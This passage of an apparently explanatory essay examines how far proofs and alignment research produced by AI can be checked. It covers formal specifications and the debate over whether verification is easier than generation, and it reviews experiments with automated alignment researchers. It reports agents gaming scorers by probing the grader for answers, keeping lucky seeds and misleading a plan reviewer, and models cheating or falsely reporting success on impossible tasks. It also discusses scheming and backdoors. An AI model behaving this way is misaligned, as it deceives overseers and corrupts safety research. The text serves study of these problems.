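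So the conjecture is false, and would be even if the objection to OpenAI's construction were correct. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point, but adds that Zhou's paper gives only one pair of groups, so it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family. The audit includes one detailed assessment of the chapter containing OpenAI's construction, which found the construction sound. The reference site MathWorld cites OpenAI's counterexample in its entry, and *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics, lists a formalisation of Zhou's that takes some of the ingredients as assumptions.

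Sienicki and Sienicki recommend distinguishing between the proposition in the Lean code, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement in the announcement. Their audit also shows how critics can make mistakes. An early review had found an apparent error in OpenAI's proof about quantum games, where a formula seemed to use the probability of winning instead of the probability of losing. The formula was correct in the typeset paper, but software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar that marks a loss. The reviewers withdrew the objection.

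### Specifications that a useless program satisfies

For software, the specification is the statement to get right. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and asks for a proof that the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The table shows what happens as the programmer adds conditions.

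| The output must be in order and … | A wrong program that passes | Its output for 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing more) | Returns an empty list | (empty) |
| have the same length as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| have the same length and use only values from the input | Repeats the smallest value | 1, 1, 1 |
| have the same length and use all the input's values and no others | Lists each value once, then repeats the largest | 1, 2, 2 |
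| contain each value exactly as often as the input does | None | 1, 1, 2 |

The fourth specification looks complete, and a tired reviewer could easily approve it. The last one fully determines the output, because only one list satisfies it for each input, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes.

Specifications of real software, such as the no-crash property that Claude proved for open-source libraries, have the same kind of gap. The theorem that lean-zip recovers the original data after compressing it would also be true of a program that copied the data without compressing it.

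A human programmer wouldn't submit a sorting program that returns an empty list, because they know what sorting is for. An AI agent probably knows too, but if its training rewards only accepted proofs, it has an incentive to find the easiest program that meets the specification. If it also writes the specification, it has an incentive to write a weak one.

### How often formal statements are faithful

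In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the result. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalisation without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent checked the algebraic geometry, where Meta reported about 60%, and found that the successes were exactly the results Mathlib already contained.

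Besides using Lean, Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness and cheating, but mainly with other AI models. Those checks evidently missed errors that experts spotted quickly.

The figures for OpenAI's October release are far better, but they measure something easier. At most 87% of the 290 theorems have Lean code that states the paper's main result, and some of those statements could still contain mistakes. Neither figure estimates how often AI systems formalise statements correctly in general. Meta's project had to define many concepts from scratch, and the two reviewers checked selected books rather than a random sample. The success rate probably depends most on whether a reviewed library already has the definitions, as it did for the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's agents proved.

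### Testing, consequences and restatement

People can catch many wrong statements without reading thousands of lines of definitions, most easily by trying small cases. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 exposes the faulty Fermat statement, and evaluating the misleading Goldbach theorem at n = 20 gives 3 + 3. The Lean service that ran the six kernel checks displayed this discrepancy when Karazoupis had it compute the values. But testing works only if a computer can evaluate the statement, and it usually can't when the statement involves abstract concepts like those in the Hodge conjecture.

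Another way to check a statement is to prove consequences that should follow from it. From a correct Goldbach theorem, one can derive the equation p + q = n in a single step, but the same attempt with the weakened version would get stuck. For the sporadic groups, one could prove that each has the known number of elements, which is 7,920 for the smallest. For the sorting program, one could prove that only one output meets the specification for any given input, and the attempt would fail for the first four rows of the table. This last test is powerful, but it works only when there is exactly one right answer, and most software can behave acceptably in many ways.

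A third method is to have somebody else formalise the same statement from the original text, without seeing the first version, and then to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. If the proof fails, people know where to look for a mistake. If it succeeds, both versions are right or both contain the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely when the original text is ambiguous, or when the same AI model writes both versions. Translating the Lean code back into English is a weaker check because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, somebody then has to establish that this translation is faithful too.

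AI models can also help to compare a text with its formal version. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two Navier–Stokes bounds, it described each discrepancy after about three minutes. But they had told it which lemma to examine and that they suspected a mismatch, and they still had to check its answers by hand, a task they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. A reported mismatch gives people something specific to verify, but if the model reports none, they have only its answer to rely on, as Meta did.

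## How far alignment research can be checked by machine

How much of alignment research a machine can check depends on the kind of work. Someone who formalises a famous theorem can compare the result with a textbook, but alignment research has few textbooks, and some of its most important conclusions are judgements that nobody has tried to state formally.

### Three tasks and how they would fail

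A developer might give an AI system any of these tasks:

- **Sandbox proof.** Prove that the sandbox in which an AI agent runs never sends data to an address outside an approved list. The code and the claim are both formal, so a proof assistant can check the proof.
- **Honesty experiment.** Find a training method that makes a model lie less often under pressure. A program can put test questions to the trained model and compute a score.
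- **Safety argument.** Argue that the next model is safe to deploy because it is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. People or other models have to read the argument and judge it.

The table applies four kinds of failure from the earlier sections to these tasks, and shows who would notice.

| Failure | Sandbox proof | Honesty experiment | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
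| No answer | The prover runs out of time. Engineers notice at once. | No method raises the score. Researchers notice at once. | The right conclusion is "we can't tell", but the AI gives a verdict anyway. Perhaps nobody notices. |
| Instability | The proof breaks after a harmless edit. Engineers notice and lose time. | The gain disappears with different random numbers. Researchers notice if they repeat the run. | The verdict changes when somebody rewords the question. Reviewers notice if they ask twice. |
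| Wrong acceptance | A bug in the checker lets a false proof through. A second checker may catch it. | The AI games the score. A test it has never seen may catch it. | A flawed argument persuades the reviewers. Perhaps nobody notices before deployment. |
| Wrong statement | An approved address forwards data elsewhere. A security tester may notice. | The questions don't measure honesty in real use. Users may notice later. | The definition of scheming omits the dangerous behaviour. Perhaps nobody notices before deployment. |

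When a sandbox proof fails, the engineers mostly just lose time, because they can see that they have no proof. But reviewers who have been persuaded by a bad safety argument can't tell it from a good one.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Plans to hand alignment research to AI usually assume that checking research takes much less effort than doing it. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave this as a main reason for OpenAI's plan at the time. Under that plan, people would build an AI system better than they are at alignment research, let it do most of the work of figuring out how to align a superintelligence, and spend their own time evaluating the results.

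Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Most people can tell which of two smartphones is better without being able to build either. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds the code behind Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anybody can quickly find out whether the site works. (They can't quickly find out whether it is secure.)

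Leike's most relevant example is peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree on a wrong decision.

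He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, purely human research would be in trouble too, because somebody who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one, using an example from the halting problem. Writing a program that halts takes a few seconds, but no algorithm can determine whether any given program halts. He thinks people believe the claim because they have in mind problems like logic puzzles, which computer scientists group together because their solutions are easy to check.

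The example is correct, but it compares writing one program of your choice with checking every possible program. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject any that comes without a proof, and the author of a countdown loop can easily supply its ranking function as proof. Several of Wentworth's critics made this point. It helps with alignment research only where there is a proof or a decisive test that the customer can demand.

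Wentworth's argument about adversaries is stronger. A reviewer has to search everywhere for a flaw that an author can deliberately hide in just one place. Leike partly agrees. He points out that a malicious AI could plant a back door in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He also thinks that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

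Optimists propose having other AI systems look for the flaws, because people can usually confirm a flaw once it is pointed out, even if they would never have found it themselves. In some contests, programmers write code with deliberately concealed faults. One of Wentworth's critics found that even lay readers could soon recognise the fault in the winning entries once they knew where it was.

A machine can check the claim that a flaw exists, because a working attack is a certificate. But the claim that no flaws remain usually has no certificate. A reviewer who fixes every flaw the AI reports will eventually get a report that lists none, and have to decide whether to believe it.

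Wentworth also offers a counting argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ ten-page proposals would persuade a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that picks persuasive proposals at random would be right once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. The obvious objection is that the same calculation applies to human authors, whose persuasive proposals are not almost all wrong. Wentworth answers that human authors can see how they arrived at an idea and can trust that process, whereas an AI may think so differently that it could more easily fake a human-looking argument than follow one.

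So the dispute depends more on how the AI was trained than on a general law about checking. A reviewer can mostly ignore the AI's motives if its training rewarded proofs that a checker accepts, but the counting argument has some force if its training rewarded human approval.

### Evaluating the output and evaluating the process

Joe Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that we can decide whether to trust a piece of work by examining the output or by examining the process that produced it. For example, someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because physics professors wrote it.

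People use both methods on their colleagues' research, usually with good evidence that the colleagues are trying to get things right. They have less evidence that AI systems are trying to get things right, so they need to be better at examining the output. This weakens Leike's argument that human research would face the same problem, since people would have more reason to trust a human who solved the alignment problem than an AI system that did.

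Carlsmith then sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, a measurement settles the matter. An example is lowering the rate at which a model cheats on a test.
- In normal science, people have to interpret experiments, but they can test each interpretation with further experiments. He puts most empirical alignment research here, and thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work.
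- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Philosophy and forecasts about the distant future are examples, and so are overall strategies for AI safety. People have a poor record here, and their disagreements persist.

He worries most about conceptual research. Alignment researchers already disagree about which of their field's existing work is good, so it is unclear whose standard an AI system should meet. Dividing an evaluation into small tasks may not help enough. For example, a large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even if AI systems debated it in front of them.

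Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He would automate empirical research first, then use the automated labour to improve the methods for evaluating the rest of alignment research, for example by running many experiments on AI debate. But he acknowledges that such experiments need questions with known answers, and conceptual research has few of those. He also accepts that any argument for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into one estimate of the risk.

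In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who had by then moved to Anthropic, reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress, for reasons they don't really understand. He doesn't think this rules out automation, because much alignment research has a measurable outcome. During 2025 Claude took over nearly all of the team's research coding and most of its transcript reading. It also ran automated audits, in which one model tries to elicit bad behaviour from another and a third grades the result. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available.

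### Agents working on weak-to-strong supervision

Two experiments in 2026 tested how well AI agents do research when a program can score the result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues published the first in April, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. It was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than they are.

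In the main task, a small model labelled which of two chatbot answers was better, and a larger model had to learn from those labels even though many were wrong. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

    (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels but reaches 75% with the teacher's, the score is 0.75.

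Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents shared their findings on a forum, and they improved much faster when each started with a different research direction.

The score of 0.97 needs some discounting, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They used this in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

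- They trained the same model with many different random numbers, kept the luckiest version and built on it.
- They extracted the correct answers from the scoring program. An agent changed its answer to one question, left the rest alone, and saw whether the score went up. It did this for the five questions it was least sure of.
- On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they didn't need the teacher at all.
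- On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which of those models tended to be right.

Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Tests on harder problems from other sources didn't expose the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, because those problems contained the same patterns.

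The researchers also tried the agents' ideas on new tasks. The best idea worked on both mathematics and coding, which is good evidence that it was more than a trick. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the idea badly. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

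### Agents reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task closer to everyday safety work (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had to find training methods that reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one processor.

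Several public tests measured each kind of misbehaviour. For each test, the researchers computed how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on only some of the tests. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, and they kept one test secret for each kind of misbehaviour.

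The agents' top method did better than the untrained model on all ten secret tests. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When an auditing model held simulated conversations of one, three and five turns with the small models, the trained versions scored better than the untrained ones for almost every kind of misbehaviour and conversation length. The results of the secret tests and audits are much stronger evidence than a high score on the tests the agents were optimising for, because neither had guided the agents' search.

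The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every kind, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people submitted one proposal each without testing it, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each kind and kept the best. If 150 methods were all equally good and chance moved each score by about two points, the highest score would still be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues recognise both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

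In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The model trained on its best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been optimising the score on this same kind of audit, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on problems the audit doesn't cover.

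Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to check all 1,601 of the agents' attempts for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent imitated the format of a test in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

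Both experiments show that AI agents can already do useful alignment research when a program scores the result. They don't test whether agents can decide what to measure. People chose the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and a dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to test for would not affect any of the scores.

### Why trust earned on easy claims does not transfer

Despite such successes, the same systems can be much less reliable on harder questions, even with the same checks. Suppose an AI system works on 1,000 easy claims and 1,000 hard ones, and the checker accepts two wrong results from each set.

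| | Easy claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct results accepted | 600 | 10 |
| Wrong results accepted | 2 | 2 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 0.3% | 17% |

The checker accepted the same number of wrong results on the easy claims as on the hard ones. But it accepted 600 correct results on the easy claims and only ten on the hard claims, so one in six of the accepted hard results is wrong, compared with 0.3% of the accepted easy results. To reach 0.3% on the hard claims, the checker would have to accept one-sixtieth as many errors. A developer who pooled all 2,000 claims would report that 0.7% of accepted results were wrong, which hides the high error rate on the hard claims.

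The example favors the system, because the system would probably produce more wrong results on hard claims. Suppose it submits a wrong result whenever it can't find the right one, and the checker misses one wrong result in 200. On the easy claims, the system submits 400 wrong results and the checker accepts two. On the hard claims, it submits 990 and the checker accepts about five, so a third of the accepted results are wrong.

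A system that answered "unknown" when stuck would avoid most of these errors, but current models don't do this reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

When correct results are rare, the share of errors among accepted results depends on the checker. A proof assistant accepts a wrong result only if it has a bug or the theorem is misstated, so that share can stay tiny. People judging whether an argument is convincing may well miss more than one error in 200.

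Measuring the error rate on hard claims is also difficult because there are so few accepted results. Even if somebody later established the truth about all 12, finding two errors would be compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Bowkis and colleagues suggest building a larger sample from questions that experts can judge but the reviewers can't, and from research finished after the model's training data ends. Both would help, but these questions are easier than ones no expert can answer.

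### Combining results into a safety assessment

Deciding whether to deploy a model requires combining many results. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this step could go catastrophically wrong even if each result is correct and no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose that a reviewer starts out thinking that a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and then reads ten papers. Each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so its probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how models work. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and the papers therefore prove nothing, the probability of scheming is about

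    0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or 5%, which is about fifty times as high.

Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't count on this kind of correction, because deploying a dangerous model might be the experiment that exposes the mistake.

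They also expect AI systems' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as naming a file so that the model being tested can tell it is in a test for scheming.

There is some evidence that the agents approach problems in similar ways. In the experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods proposed against flattery used the same basic training technique, as did 95% of those against power-seeking. This similarity did no obvious harm in the experiment, because secret tests could show whether the technique worked. It would matter more in a safety argument without such a test. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting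 results many times, which would catch lucky runs but not a mistaken assumption that every copy of the model shares.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mostly theoretical. They give good reasons to expect undetected errors, but they can't say how common such errors will be, and undetected errors are hard to count. Leike would reply that the first automated researchers will be about as capable as people, so experts will be able to understand their work. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about arguments that no human can follow, but a weaker one to the worry about shared assumptions, since experts can understand every step of an argument and still hold the same mistaken assumption.

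One proposed remedy is to break a difficult judgement into smaller questions that people can answer reliably. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue about a claim until the disagreement narrows to a single point that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, will still be matters of judgement. The answers will also be probabilities that depend on each other, and current methods don't have a good way to combine them.

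### Proposals for proved safety guarantees

A more radical way to avoid relying on judgement is to turn the safety argument into a theorem. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate.

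An AI system that controls an insulin pump is a fairly easy case. The world model would be equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin and food, with ranges for whatever differs between patients. The specification could be that blood sugar stays above a dangerous level with a probability of at least 99.99%. The verifier would have to prove this for every patient and every meal within the ranges. If a patient did something the equations left out, such as running a marathon, the theorem would still be true but would no longer protect the patient.

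Size is a bigger obstacle in practice than undecidability, which developers can avoid by choosing a system they are able to verify. A theorem about everything a 175-billion-parameter network might do has to include those parameters, so stating it would take 175 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Developers can get around this with a filter like the one Melo and colleagues describe. For the pump, a small program could test each proposed dose against the equations and block any dose it couldn't prove safe.

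The most serious objection is that people don't know how to write the world model and the specification for a general-purpose assistant. The model would have to predict how people respond to what the assistant tells them. The specification would have to define harm, which is hard because the same explanation of a poison can help a doctor or a murderer. Forbidding every answer that could conceivably contribute to harm would rule out most useful answers, while a looser specification might permit something terrible that its writers hadn't considered.

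Wentworth makes a similar point about ordinary software. Suppose a contractor delivers a large program and the customer wants to verify that it does what they need. Expressing those needs in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program, and often the customer doesn't understand them well enough to try.

Since 2024, progress has been very uneven across the three parts. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, as Anthropic's eleven-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and its proofs about 123 software libraries show. Given a good world model and specification, finding the proof might no longer be the hardest step. But neither achievement makes it easier to define harm, since mathematicians had agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries and programmers already knew how to define a crash.

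For now, proved guarantees are most realistic for the ordinary software around an AI system, such as its sandbox and the program that controls which files it may read. The specifications for this software don't have to mention harm, and Amazon's verified authorisation program shows that companies can use verified software of this kind at scale. A verified sandbox would limit what a badly behaved agent could do, but it wouldn't show that the safety research the agent produces inside it is correct.
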